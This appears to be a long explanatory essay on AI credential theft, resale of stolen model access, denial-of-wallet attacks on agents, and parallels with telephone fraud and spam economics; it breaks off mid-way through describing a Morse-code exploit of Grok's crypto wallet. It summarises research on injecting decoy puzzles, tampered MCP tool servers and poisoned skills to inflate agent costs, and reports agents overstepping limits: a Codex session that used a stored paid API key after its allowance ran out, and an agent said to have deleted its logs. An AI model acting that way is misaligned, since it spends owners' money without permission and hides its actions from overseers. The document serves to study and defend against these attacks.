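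Google's security teams found that exposed or stolen cloud credentials were the most common way for outsiders to gain access. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes, among other cases, a group that Google tracks as UNC6993, which ran a fake application page for joining a group of AI users. The page persuaded people to paste in the data their browser used to prove they had logged in, so the group needed neither a password nor a second login step. Telephone fraudsters similarly rang cardholders and asked them to "verify" their numbers.

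Once inside, the thieves try to keep their access. They create new keys from the stolen account, search the company's code and databases for more credentials, and use one account to get into others. Cancelling only the first key may therefore not shut them out. The attacker on METR's server had also added a login to keep access.

The victim may also be slow to find out. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says many providers don't limit an account's tokens because they don't want to interrupt customers whose needs are hard to predict. They add up the usage and bill for it at the end of a cycle, so a thief can also use the account without interruption until then.

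### What Google found, and who buys the access

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on November 2 with Google's incident-response business Mandiant, gives the largest losses so far. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and at some organizations they reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves' access. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the cases involved several cloud and model providers, so they do not reflect a weakness specific to Google's cloud.

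Sysdig had already estimated in 2024 that a thief using the best models of the time could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day. Google's figure describes charges on real accounts, but it does not show how large a typical theft is, because companies call in Mandiant for serious incidents, not $300 thefts. Google also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security services.

Google contrasts these thefts with cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Cryptojacking uses up resources gradually, whereas a stolen model account can run up a huge charge in hours. Google expects criminals to prefer model accounts from now on. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google has begun to see some criminals specialize in breaking in while others run what it calls LLM Mixers, gateways that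 pool access to many models and resell it to criminal customers.

A mixer sits between the buyer and the stolen accounts, which probably makes the business harder to disrupt. If a victim cancels a key, the operator can route requests through another account, and customers may not notice. The businesses that supply numbers for international revenue share fraud protect themselves similarly by replacing their numbers every few days.

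One such service is Jet Night, which sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that Google believes Jet Night runs on stolen keys. At Fable's list price, $60 buys 1.5 million output tokens, so a legitimate seller would lose money on any customer who used much more than that. A seller who pays nothing for tokens can offer unlimited use without that loss. The price is suspicious but does not prove theft, since a company might sell below cost to attract customers or run cheaper models than it advertises. David advises buyers to treat a price far below the provider's own as a warning.

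The most dramatic version of the story is in the headline of Antipov's *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (2026), on the Russian news site SecurityLab, which combines 500,000 requests in eight hours with the $60 plans and a bill of almost $1 million for the victim. That is about 17 requests a second, which is easy for a program but far beyond a person. If those requests had produced the whole bill, each would have cost nearly $2, which is possible but high. At Fable's price, $2 buys 250,000 tokens of input, about as much text as two novels, or 50,000 tokens of output.

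Google's wording makes the figure of $2 per request unlikely. It says cumulative charges reached $1 million at some organizations, and it puts charges for a single day at "exceeding $100,000." If one victim had lost almost $1 million in eight hours, Google would surely have used that as its daily figure. The headline more likely combines a burst of requests with a total that built up over a longer time. If the burst cost $100,000, each request cost 20 cents, which at Fable's price would cover 25,000 tokens of input, an ordinary amount for one step of an AI agent. The headline also presents the sale of stolen access as fact, but David reports it only as something Google believes.

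Some people buy unofficial access to AI models for reasons other than price. Unit 42 describes a gray market of "transfer stations", mostly short-lived sellers who offer model access at a fraction of the retail price. It attributes their growth to the cost of the best models and to some providers not serving certain regions. In 2024, Sysdig found that some thieves sold access to people whom a provider had banned or to buyers in countries under sanctions. Stolen telephone calls had similar customers, including drug traffickers who did not want their calls traced. Lower official prices would not win back buyers who are barred from buying officially.

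### Commands and content in one channel

*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, a May 2024 essay by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, compares language models to the tone-controlled telephone network that blue boxes exploited. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, and each change might block a particular trick, but similar tricks remained possible until the network carried commands and voices separately.

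Schneier argues that the same is true of language models, because they too receive commands and content together. He says developers can block any one attack once they know about it, but not the whole class. His examples include a car dealership's chatbot that somebody tricked into selling a car for $1, and an email assistant that forwards its owner's mail and deletes the evidence when an incoming message contains a command to do so.

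AT&T could keep the conversation away from the controls without losing anything, because a telephone switch never needed to understand the conversation. A model is harder to protect this way because it has to act on what it reads. If a customer writes that a parcel went to an old address, the support bot can only help if those words affect what it does next. Schneier therefore expects piecemeal defenses, such as training models to resist known attacks, filtering their inputs and restricting what they can reach, though he leaves open the possibility that a researcher may one day find a way to separate the conversation from the controls.

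One commenter objected that we trust human assistants even though people can trick them too. Schneier replied that the interesting question is whether people and AI systems make the same kinds of mistakes, since we have millennia of experience with human mistakes. The support chatbots are a good example. A human employee in a parcel company's call center might well fall for a sad story about a lost package, but would be unlikely to write a computer program for a stranger.

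Schneier's claim that models modify themselves in response to what they read is true of training but not of ordinary use. In ordinary use, the model's parameters stay fixed, and a visitor's text affects only the replies in that conversation, unless the system stores the text and feeds it back in later. An attacker who talks a chatbot into misbehaving in one session has usually not changed it for the next visitor.

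The METR theft is a poor example of Schneier's argument, even though an outsider got an agent to give away a secret by typing a request in plain language. The sign-in check was broken, so the attacker was typing where the researcher typed, and the agent had no way to know that this was someone else. The attacker did not hide a command inside material the agent was supposed to treat as content. A separate channel for commands would not have helped, because the attacker already had access to that channel. The closest telephone equivalent is a PBX whose remote access feature has stopped requiring a code.

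Even if the agent had refused to reveal the key, the attacker could probably have found it, because it was on the same computer and the attacker had managed to add a login there. Schneier's argument explains why METR could not have relied on telling the agent to keep the key secret. That instruction would have been part of the same text as the attacker's request, and an agent might have followed either. It would have been safer to keep the key on another machine, in a small program that attaches it to each outgoing request. The attacker could then have used the models through the researcher's computer but could not have taken the key, and the theft would have ended when METR switched the computer off.

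The one-channel problem fits cheap abuse better than expensive abuse. Getting a bolognese recipe out of Amazon's bot requires persuading a model to ignore its instructions, and it costs Amazon a few cents. The thieves in Google's cases spent more than $100,000 in a day without having to persuade a model of anything, because the provider accepted their credentials as valid. The attack on the coding assistant Cline, which began with one sentence in a report and ended in a malicious update, shows how manipulating a model can lead to the misuse of credentials. Any agent that reads text from strangers and can also reach credentials is open to the same kind of attack.

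## How can an attacker run up an AI bill without taking anything?

The thieves in Google's cases got tokens to use or sell at their victims' expense. An attacker who only wants to run up the victim's bill doesn't need a stolen key, because a public chatbot or agent will do expensive work for anyone who can get it started. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, includes this weakness in its list of AI risks as "unbounded consumption". Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* applies the term to applications that let users run a model excessively and without control. The entry's seven examples include denial of wallet (running up the victim's bill), overloading a service until it fails, and copying a model by collecting its answers.

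### Why a request has no fixed price

The owner of a telephone system could calculate in advance the most that fraud could cost in a day. With one call at a time on each line, calls on 20 lines at $1 a minute could cost at most 20 × 1,440 × $1 = $28,800. Call forwarding loosened that limit, but each minute still had a listed price. Model providers also list a price per token, but nobody knows how many tokens a request will use until the model has finished.

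The simplest way to run up a bill is to ask for a very long reply, which an attacker can do in a dozen words. On GPT-6 Astra, the longest possible reply is 128,000 tokens and costs $6.40. Deployers can set a lower maximum for each reply, which works for a chatbot that answers once and stops.

Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the deployer pays for that text as output. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) points out that because providers often hide this reasoning, two identical answers can differ widely in cost without the user, or sometimes even the developer, being able to see why. How hard a question is for a person is a poor guide to how much reasoning a model will produce. On average, three reasoning models used 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku puzzle and 8,923 on a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. At Fable's output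 price, the Sudoku would cost 84 cents and the Olympiad problem 36 cents. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such models may produce long, repetitive reasoning even for 2+3.

Conversation history adds to the cost because a chat program, like an agent loop, sends all the earlier text again at every turn. Suppose each turn adds 500 tokens, question and answer together. The first turn sends 500 tokens, the second 1,000 and the hundredth 50,000. Over 100 turns that makes

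500 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100) = 500 × 5,050 = 2,525,000 input tokens,

although the conversation itself is only 50,000 tokens long. At Fable's input price of $8 per million tokens, this costs $20.20. A chat of 200 turns would cost $80.40, four times as much for twice the length.

Prompt caching cuts the bill from $20.20 to about 90 cents, not counting any extra charge for storing the text. Only 50,000 of the 2,525,000 tokens are new, and they cost 40 cents. The other 2,475,000 are repeats, which cost about 50 cents at the cached rate of $0.20 per million. The cost of the repeats still grows with the square of the conversation's length, but it is much smaller than without caching. If 400 of the 500 tokens in each turn are the model's answer, the hundred answers cost $1.60, more than the cached history.

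A turn limit makes the bill rise in proportion to the number of turns. If the deployer ends every chat after 20 turns, one chat sends 105,000 input tokens, which cost 84 cents without caching. An attacker can open more chats, but five of them, with 100 turns in all, cost $4.20, compared with $20.20 for a single 100-turn chat.

Retrieved documents and tool results also become part of the history. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had an agent fetch a three-page document through a search tool and added 400 tokens of padding to the first page. Each of the next three model calls carried about 404 extra tokens, even though the later pages had no padding. When they padded every page, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens. These amounts are tiny, but whoever controls a web page or tool that an agent uses can add tokens to every later call in the session.

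Finally, some agents can start other agents. If one message from a visitor causes an agent to start ten others, and each of those starts ten more, 111 agents are running, each with its own history and tool calls.

### From sponge examples to reasoning attacks

Researchers knew that inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of computation before there were public chatbots to attack. *Sponge Examples*, by Shumailov and colleagues (2020, published 2021), described inputs crafted to make a neural network use as much energy as possible. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarized the work and warned that such inputs could slow a system down or make it unavailable. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), energy use and delay rose about 30-fold on language models whose internals the attacker could examine. In a test on a commercial translation service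 whose internals were hidden, a single input raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. These experiments measured energy use and delay, not money.

Providers bill for reasoning tokens, so an attacker can run up a bill by making a model reason more. *OverThink* (Kumar and colleagues) describes an attack that plants a decoy puzzle in material an application will read, such as a web page. When an innocent user asks an ordinary question, the application fetches the page, and the model works through the puzzle before answering correctly. The number of reasoning tokens rose 13-fold, 46-fold and 12-fold on three sets of test questions, and up to 17-fold in coding agents. Images worked less well, raising the number at most 2.7-fold.

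Kumar and colleagues list GPT-5.5 Pro at $270 per million output tokens. At that price, an answer with 1,000 reasoning tokens costs 27 cents, and one with 46 times as many would cost $12.42. That is a lot for one question, but the attacker has to wait for somebody to ask it, and the attack works only if the application reads a source the attacker can edit. The maximum length of a reply also limits the damage.

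### The 658-fold figure

That bound doesn't hold for an agent that calls tools, because it produces many replies for one request. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that could inflate an agent's cost per query up to 658 times, a figure Tech Times reported in June 2026 in *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash*. The attack tampered with the text of the MCP servers through which an agent reached its tools. A tampered server kept the agent calling the same tool and writing long output each time before the server returned the real result.

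The researchers tested Qwen-3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, a DeepSeek version of Llama, Mistral Large, Seed-32B and GLM-4.5-Air. They ran all six models on their own hardware, in a simulator they built by modifying an existing agent program, with canned tool results. The 464 test queries came from two public collections, and each needed only one tool. For the baseline, each model answered the same queries with the original, non-malicious server.

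The 658 is a ratio of output tokens. Mistral Large wrote 57,255 tokens per query with the tampered server and 87 with the untampered one. At Fable's output price, a query would cost $2.29 with the tampered server and a third of a cent with the other. Nobody received these bills, since the researchers ran the models themselves, though they too call the increase a cost in their abstract.

Mistral's ratio is so large mainly because its baseline was only 87 tokens. Seed-32B had the lowest ratio, 65-fold, yet it wrote 85,037 tokens under attack, about 50% more than Mistral. The experiment's settings also affected the result. Each reply was limited to 16,384 tokens, and a matched rival attack made six tool calls, which suggests a ceiling of about 98,000 tokens. With more calls allowed, the ratio could have been higher.

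The agents usually still finished the job, so a user might notice nothing. Llama completed 96.2 percent of the tasks in one collection while under attack, compared with 98.1 percent normally. Some models dropped further, and the DeepSeek version of Llama fell from 95.4 to 76.3 percent in the other collection. Other work on the same machine ran about half as fast, so the attack also harms an owner who pays for hardware instead of tokens.

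### Attacks on business software and coding agents

A flat fee protects the customer from a surprise bill, but the seller still pays for the tokens. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studied software companies that charge their customers a subscription and run agents for them. A malicious customer could get an agent to keep checking whether a background process had finished, long after the agent had done the actual task. In all three runs of one test, the agent made 200 tool calls instead of five and stopped only because 200 was the limit. The largest increase in any test was 93.88-fold, counted in requests to the software. The researchers chose the tasks and simulated the background process, so the results are for cases favorable to the attacker.

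Coding agents can load "skills", files of instructions that people write and share. *SkillBloat* (2026) reports that poisoned skills multiplied total token use by 5.4 to 10.2 on average, depending on the agent and model, and by 75.86 in the worst case. The cost of one very simple task for OpenAI's Codex rose from $0.21 to $5.41. Limits on output length reduced the increase but sometimes stopped the agent from completing its task.

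Zhang and colleagues provide the best measurements of the cost in dollars. Their main experiment had 243 sessions on six model families, in which a tool the agent already used returned padded results and prompted the agent to ask for more. They had list prices for 69 attacked sessions and nine normal ones. The attacked sessions had a median cost of 72 cents and a maximum of $3.40. The normal sessions had a median of 1.4 cents and a maximum of 2.5 cents. The normal sessions had a different task, so the 50-fold gap between the medians is only a rough guide.

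Zhang and colleagues also give a much larger number, 14,293, which they get by comparing all the input in a session with the input of its first call. That first input could be very short, and some growth of this kind happens in any long session, even without an attacker.

| Experiment | What the ratio counts | Compared with | Largest increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumar and colleagues | Reasoning tokens | Same question, clean source | 46-fold |
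| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens | Same query, honest tool | 658-fold |
| Yu and colleagues | Requests to the software | Same task, no attack | 93.88-fold |
| *SkillBloat* | All tokens | Same task, clean skill | 75.86-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens in a session | First call of the same session | 14,293-fold |

These ratios can't be ranked against each other or converted directly into dollars. Attacks can also fail. On Llama, all nine of Zhang and colleagues' most direct attacks ended within two turns because the agent stopped. When the researchers held both attacked and normal sessions to four turns, the attack raised the cost by at most 31 percent, and one version on one provider cost 12 percent less than normal use. Most of the damage therefore comes from keeping the agent running, and padding matters much less in a short session.

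The same researchers measured what old tool results cost after accounting for caching. They ran 12 tasks on each of two providers, Groq and Mistral, under three policies: keep every old result, delete old results, or replace them with short summaries. Keeping everything cost 21 to 36 percent more than the alternatives. But on tasks that depended on earlier results, agents that deleted them succeeded only twice in 12 attempts, while agents that used summaries succeeded 10 or 11 times.

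*Clawdrain*, an earlier experiment described by Zhang and colleagues, attacked a realistic installation of the agent program OpenClaw through a paid model service and multiplied token use six or seven times. This was one of the smallest increases, and it came from the setting closest to ordinary use. Even at $3.40 each, ten thousand sessions would cost the victim $34,000.

### How often does it happen?

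Very few public cases show somebody running up an AI bill purely out of malice. The clearest involves the hobbyist network DN42, but people there were reacting to an agent that had come to them, and they ran up its cloud traffic rather than its model usage.

In an undated blog post, *Let's burn some Tokens!*, a blogger tired of chatbots proposes a program that would pose as an endlessly thorough customer and keep a shop's chatbot talking. The blogger guesses that one conversation with an expensive model could cost several dollars. That is plausible, since the 100-turn chat above would cost about $2.50 at Fable's prices with caching and nearly $22 without it. But the program was only a plan, and the blogger had found no existing tool like it.

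Cases may be scarce because attackers earn nothing and so rarely bother. Alternatively, victims may fail to recognize the attack, because each request could have come from a real customer, and a company that does recognize it has little reason to publish its bill. Zhang and colleagues say they did not assess how common their attack is or why anyone would carry it out.

Attackers have opportunities to do this. *AgentDoS*, an earlier test that Zhang and colleagues cite, found 36 flaws that could exhaust resources in 16 of 20 open-source agents. Zhang and colleagues read the code of 95 randomly chosen public MCP projects and found only one that limited cost.

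OWASP moved unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth place in the August 2026 edition of its list. The rise is weak evidence that attacks have become more common. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an analysis by the security firm Citadelo, explains that a vote among practitioners determined most of the ranking and incident data only 25 percent. The category also includes model copying and service outages, so even a ranking based only on incidents would be weak evidence about denial of wallet. Citadelo links the rise to reasoning models and to agents that turn one request into many operations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP attributed it to the resources and costs needed to deal with the problem.

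### Agents that do it by themselves

Many of the large bills reported publicly came from agents that kept making calls with no attacker involved. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and Mandiant. An agent was reconciling a financial company's accounts when it met a corrupted empty value. The tool for handling the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, which cost about $50,000. That is about $3.33 a call, enough to buy 417,000 uncached input tokens at Fable's price, so either the calls were very large or the total includes more than model use.

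Other accidents were slower or smaller:

- Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million on Claude for coding tasks, and nobody noticed for nearly five months, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*.
- A developer's Codex session ran out of its subscription allowance, then wrote its own program to continue through a paid API key stored in the same folder. It spent $453 in a day. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, the developer accepts part of the blame for the incident, for having extended to Codex the trust that a different agent had earned.
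- An executive named Jenkins told Fortune about a token account that recharged a credit card by $1,000 whenever it ran dry, and blamed much of the waste on the agent's own mistakes.

Two better-known stories need more caution. In one, four cooperating agents spent $47,000 in eleven days while two of them kept asking each other for clarification. *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces it to a Medium post that a news site later picked up, so the many retellings aren't independent confirmation. In the other, *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that a Codex agent turned one request to check a user interface into 826 child tasks. The $78,000 figure is an estimate, at about $94 per task, and rests on a single news report.

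In the accounting case, a damaged record inside the company kept the agent running. Anyone able to put such a record there on purpose could have caused the same loss without writing a clever prompt. The accident cost almost 15,000 times as much as the most expensive session in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, probably because the experimenters ended their sessions and nothing stopped the accounting agent.

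Telling the two apart afterwards requires records of what the agent read and did. Billing data shows only how much somebody used, and it often comes late. InfoQ (2026) notes that cloud billing alerts lag about a day behind spending, whether the cause is a runaway agent or a leaked credential. The agent's own logs would settle the question, but in the case Cross describes, the agent had deleted most of them.

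## When does abuse pay, and what does the economics of spam add?

A runaway agent costs its owner money without anyone profiting, but most people who abuse a telephone line or an AI account hope to gain something. They tend to stop when the abuse costs them more than it brings in. Email spam is a useful comparison because researchers have measured what spammers earn and identified the services they depend on.

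### A simple profit condition

Abuse pays when

n × v > A + R + F

Here n is the number of units the abuser obtains (minutes, tokens or sales) and v is what one unit is worth to the abuser. A is the cost of getting access, and R is the cost of finding buyers and collecting their money. F is the expected punishment, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty.

The value v is usually well below what the victim pays. In the example of a PBX hijacked for a weekend, the owner paid $1 a minute and the fraudster received 10 cents.

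| Abuse | What a unit earns the abuser | What limits the number of units | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selling stolen calls | A discounted call price | Number of buyers | Finding buyers and collecting payment |
| IRSF | A share of the call charge | Lines, and hours until somebody notices | Getting into a telephone system |
| Spam | A commission on each sale | Number of recipients who buy | Sending the messages |
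| Reselling AI access | A fraction of the list price | Number of buyers | Obtaining accounts or keys |
| Denial of wallet | No money | The victim's limits | The attacker's time |

If buyers of stolen calls paid 30 cents a minute, which is a guess, a 20-minute call would bring in $6. To profit, the seller would have to spend less than that on finding the buyer and collecting the money. The IRSF fraudster in the weekend example makes $7,200 without having to find any buyers.

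Most attempts at abuse fail, so the success rate matters too. If each attempt costs c and each success brings in g, attempts pay as long as the success rate is above c/g. A fraudster who spends 10 cents on each attempt to break into a PBX and earns $7,200 from each success breaks even if one attempt in 72,000 works.

Expected punishment is the hardest term to estimate. Kirk found that sellers of stolen AI logins openly advertise them as stolen, which suggests they expect very little punishment.

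### One sale in twelve million emails

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured the success rate of spam from inside the Storm botnet, a network of other people's computers that criminals controlled through malicious software. A few master servers passed orders through relays to tens of thousands of infected machines, which sent the spam. Any infected machine reachable from the internet could become a relay, so the researchers infected eight machines of their own.

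They then changed the web links in the orders that passed through their relays. The infected computers still sent the same spam to the same people, but anyone who clicked on a link reached the researchers' copy of the advertised online pharmacy. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but they got an error message when they clicked on "Checkout", so the researchers never handled card details. They counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

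The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008:

- Storm's machines received orders to send 347,590,389 emails.
- Recipients' mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of them.
- The copied pharmacy had 10,522 visits from real people.
- 28 visitors tried to buy something, 27 of them a male-enhancement product.

The 28 orders totaled $2,731.88, with one order for every 12.4 million emails. Online pharmacies typically paid spammers 40 to 50 percent of each sale, so a spammer would have earned at most about $1,366. The market price for sending spam was a little under $80 per million emails, or nearly $28,000 for this campaign. A spammer who hired a botnet at that price would have lost almost all of that money, and Kanich and colleagues calculated that sending would have had to be 20 times cheaper to be worthwhile.

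Storm kept sending the emails anyway. The researchers think its operators were advertising the pharmacy for themselves, because the pharmacy emails went to nearly the same mix of addresses as the emails that spread Storm's own software, which only the operators had a reason to send. If so, the main cost was the wages of perhaps two or three good programmers, and an extra million emails cost almost nothing.

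Storm also used spam to recruit the computers that sent it. In two other campaigns, its emails invited people to download a fake greeting-card program. The researchers substituted a harmless program, and 541 people ran it, about one for every 230,000 emails. That is over 50 times the purchase rate for pills, presumably because the card was free. The researchers estimated that such campaigns could add 3,500 to 8,500 machines a day across the whole botnet.

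"Spamalytics" estimated that the researchers' relays handled about 1.5 percent of the Storm botnet's activity. At that share, the full pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if it never paused. An IBM researcher had claimed that Storm's spam earned millions of dollars a day.

These figures are rough because, with only 28 sales, chance alone could easily have produced 19 or 40 instead. Some buyers might have given up at the payment page, while satisfied ones might have ordered again. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rates to other spam.

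Even so, the study shows why filtering never ended spam. If a better filter had stopped half the messages that got through, sales would have fallen to 14, but the operators could have made up the loss by sending twice as many emails at almost no cost. A small charge for each email would have hurt them much more. With revenue of $1,366 from 348 million emails, the campaign would have lost money if each message had cost more than about four ten-thousandths of a cent. Proposals to make every sender's computer do a little work per message are based on this reasoning.

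Attempts to use stolen AI access are similarly cheap. Kirk describes sellers who bundle stolen logins with "checkers", programs that automatically test whether each login still works, so a buyer can profit even if most of the logins are dead.

### What everyone else pays

Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Drawing on studies by researchers who had infiltrated spam operations, they put the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants who used them at about $200 million, or about $1 for every $100 that other people lost.

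The true ratio is probably higher, because the $20 billion covers only the United States and the $200 million covers the world. The $200 million is also revenue, so the spammers' profit was smaller. But any estimate of spam's cost depends on assumptions, because nobody is billed for it, and other writers often cited $50 billion. *The Economics of Spam* also compares spam with other activities that impose costs on outsiders. Spam's ratio is higher than that of car theft, according to *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*, a magazine article about the study.

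The gap between what victims lose and what abusers take in is smaller for toll fraud and stolen AI access. In the Aziz case, victims lost about $3.60 for each dollar that passed through the money launderer. Techzine reports that the AI marketplace silver.inc sold stolen access for 40 to 60 percent less than the official price, while the victims paid the full price. The victims therefore lost $1.70 to $2.50 for each dollar the seller took in. When a reseller charges 10 percent of the list price, victims lose $10 for each dollar the reseller takes in.

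These ratios compare a victim's bill with an abuser's income, so they don't measure the cost to society, which Rao and Reiley tried to estimate. Part of a bill for stolen tokens is the provider's profit, which moves from one company to another, though the victim loses the same amount either way.

A ratio of 100 to 1 means that a defence against spam can cost many times what the spammers earn and still be worth the money. It also helps explain why spam lasted so long, since hundreds of millions of people each lost a little and few had a reason to fight it. A company whose key is stolen pays the whole bill, so it has a much stronger motive to act, if it notices.

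### Three banks

Besides email, spammers need a web address, a server for the shop, a supplier who ships the goods and a way to take payment. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for which of these would be hardest to replace.

From August to October 2010, the researchers collected almost a billion web links from spam, using seven outside sources and infected machines that they monitored. Programs visited the sites and sorted them by what they sold. The researchers focused on medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They then placed more than 100 orders, and for 76 of them their card issuer told them which bank had collected the money.

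Just 13 banks handled those 76 payments. Three of them accounted for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods when sellers were weighted by the amount of spam advertising them.

The banks were a good target because they were hard to replace as well as few in number. One Russian company had registered almost 40 percent of the web addresses, but a spammer could buy a new address for less than $1. Servers were also cheap, since criminals sold control of a thousand infected computers in Asia for $5 to $10. A new account for taking card payments, however, normally took days or weeks to get and required checks by a bank and a card network. Middlemen would set one up faster, but the researchers found none who could do it in under five days, and the middlemen held back part of the seller's money in case of problems.

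The researchers kept ordering from the main sellers for four months after the study. Many of the sellers changed banks, but almost always to another of the original 13, and only one new bank appeared.

Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed that American banks refuse to pay certain kinds of charges from the few banks that served spam sellers. Investigators could identify a seller's new bank with one small purchase, faster than the seller could find another. American card issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way. The study did not test the proposal, and its 95 percent figure assumes that every site in a sales network used the same bank as the sites where the researchers had shopped.

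A partial test began in November 2011, when a large software maker started a wave of complaints about the merchant accounts of sites that sold pirated copies of its programs. Several sellers lost their accounts and stopped trading while they looked for new banks. Two others kept theirs by removing that company's software from sale, since only a brand's owner could complain about sales of its products. Online pharmacies held out better. Some demanded identity documents from new customers to keep investigators away, which also drove away many genuine buyers.

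The spam business could not absorb much extra cost. In a set of slides, Savage (2013), one of the researchers behind both studies, put its profit at 16.3 percent of revenue, after direct costs of 70.8 percent and indirect costs of 12.8 percent. A one-fifth rise in those costs would have eliminated the profit. Rao and Reiley also recommended legal action against payment processing for the same reason.

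### No commission on tokens

An IRSF fraudster with 20 open lines will fill all of them until somebody cuts the connection, because every minute pays.

Nobody pays a thief for using up tokens, so a thief who runs a stolen API key at full speed and throws away the output earns nothing. Extra tokens are worthless to a thief who has run out of uses and buyers for them. This probably makes stolen AI access less dangerous than a hijacked telephone system when the thief works alone, but it protects victims much less when the thief has a market. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes underground markets for the credentials themselves, so a thief can sell a key without using it.

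For pure denial of wallet, v is zero, so the condition fails however little the attack costs. The calculation would change if someone paid the attacker, such as a competitor who wanted the victim harmed or a victim who wanted the attack to stop.

A provider could also create a commission by accident. If an AI marketplace shared its token revenue with people who build chatbots, a dishonest builder could use stolen accounts to send traffic to their own chatbot and collect the share, just as in IRSF.

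### What does a reseller earn?

Poison Claude, the service that hoards Amazon's bonus credits, charges 5 to 15 percent of the official price per token, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that China's transfer stations sell access to Claude for as little as 10 percent of the official price. Silver.inc charged 40 to 60 percent.

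The table shows the profit on tokens that would cost $100 at the official price. The sellers' costs are not public, so three of the inputs are guesses. The cost of supply, which is what the seller spends to obtain an account or key good for those tokens, is set at either $2 or $5. Servers and customer support are set at $1, and payment fees and refunds at 10 percent of the sale price.

| Seller | Buyer pays | Profit if supply costs $2 | Profit if supply costs $5 |
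| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poison Claude, lowest price | $5 | $1.50 | −$1.50 |
| Transfer stations, lowest price | $10 | $6.00 | $3.00 |
| Poison Claude, highest price | $15 | $10.50 | $7.50 |
| Silver.inc, lowest price | $40 | $33.00 | $30.00 |
| Silver.inc, highest price | $60 | $51.00 | $48.00 |

If supply costs $2, the seller keeps between 30 and 85 percent of what buyers pay, compared with 16.3 percent in the spam business. The real margin could be lower if providers close the accounts before the seller has used up the credit. It could also be higher, because resellers have other income. Tom's Hardware reports that transfer stations secretly substitute different models for the ones they advertise and sell their customers' prompts and outputs as AI training data.

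Poison Claude would lose money if opening an account cost more in phone numbers, payment cards and labour than the $5 to $15 it charges for the account's $100 of free credit. This conclusion doesn't depend on the guesses. If its nearly 900 active users each paid $20 a month, which is another guess, they would spend about $18,000. At 10 percent of the list price, that buys about $180,000 worth of tokens, which would take about 1,800 new accounts a month, or 60 a day.

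An extra $3 in supply costs would barely affect Silver.inc. It sold access to other people's servers and accounts, so making free credits harder to get would not have affected it much. To limit the resale, owners would have to close their open servers and cancel stolen keys sooner, so that the seller has less time to use each one.

Going after the payments worked on spam but is harder here. Spam sellers needed Visa or Mastercard because ordinary Western shoppers pay by card. Silver.inc accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency, according to Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, and Poison Claude also takes cryptocurrency. PayPal can close an account, but there is no merchant's bank to complain to about a cryptocurrency payment. When card companies cut off pirate software sellers, some sellers tried Bitcoin without much success. Buyers of AI access are probably more comfortable with cryptocurrency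 than people shopping for cheap software were in 2012.

AI resale has a different bottleneck, the model providers. Every resold token from a commercial model comes from one of a few providers, which open the accounts, hand out the bonus credits and can cancel the keys. A spammer could reach inboxes through thousands of mail servers, but someone selling access to Claude has to get it from Anthropic or a provider that works with Anthropic. Transfer stations also advertise openly on GitHub, the messaging service Telegram and the Chinese shopping site Taobao, so those companies could remove the listings.

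### Agents that can call, buy or pay

The lack of a commission protects an owner only while the agent's output is text. Suppose a shop lets its agent call customers back. A visitor gives a number that earns its holder 10 cents a minute from incoming calls, and a recording at the other end keeps the agent talking. If the agent can hold 20 such calls at once for a weekend, the visitor earns the same $7,200 as the PBX fraudster without guessing an authorization code. An SMS pumper could use an agent that sends text messages on request as well as any login form. An agent that pays for outside tools is exposed too. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a tampered tool server kept agents calling the same tool, and if it had charged for each call, its operator would have made money from the repeated calls.

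An agent that can move money is the simplest target, because the attacker doesn't need a telephone company or a customer. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* describes a May 2026 case involving Grok, the chatbot that publicly answers users' posts on the social network X, and Bankrbot, an AI system that carries out cryptocurrency transactions people request in posts. Bankrbot's operator, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one.

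1. The attacker found that Grok's wallet held a Bankr membership token, which reportedly gave it wider powers to transfer funds.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok that contained Morse code.
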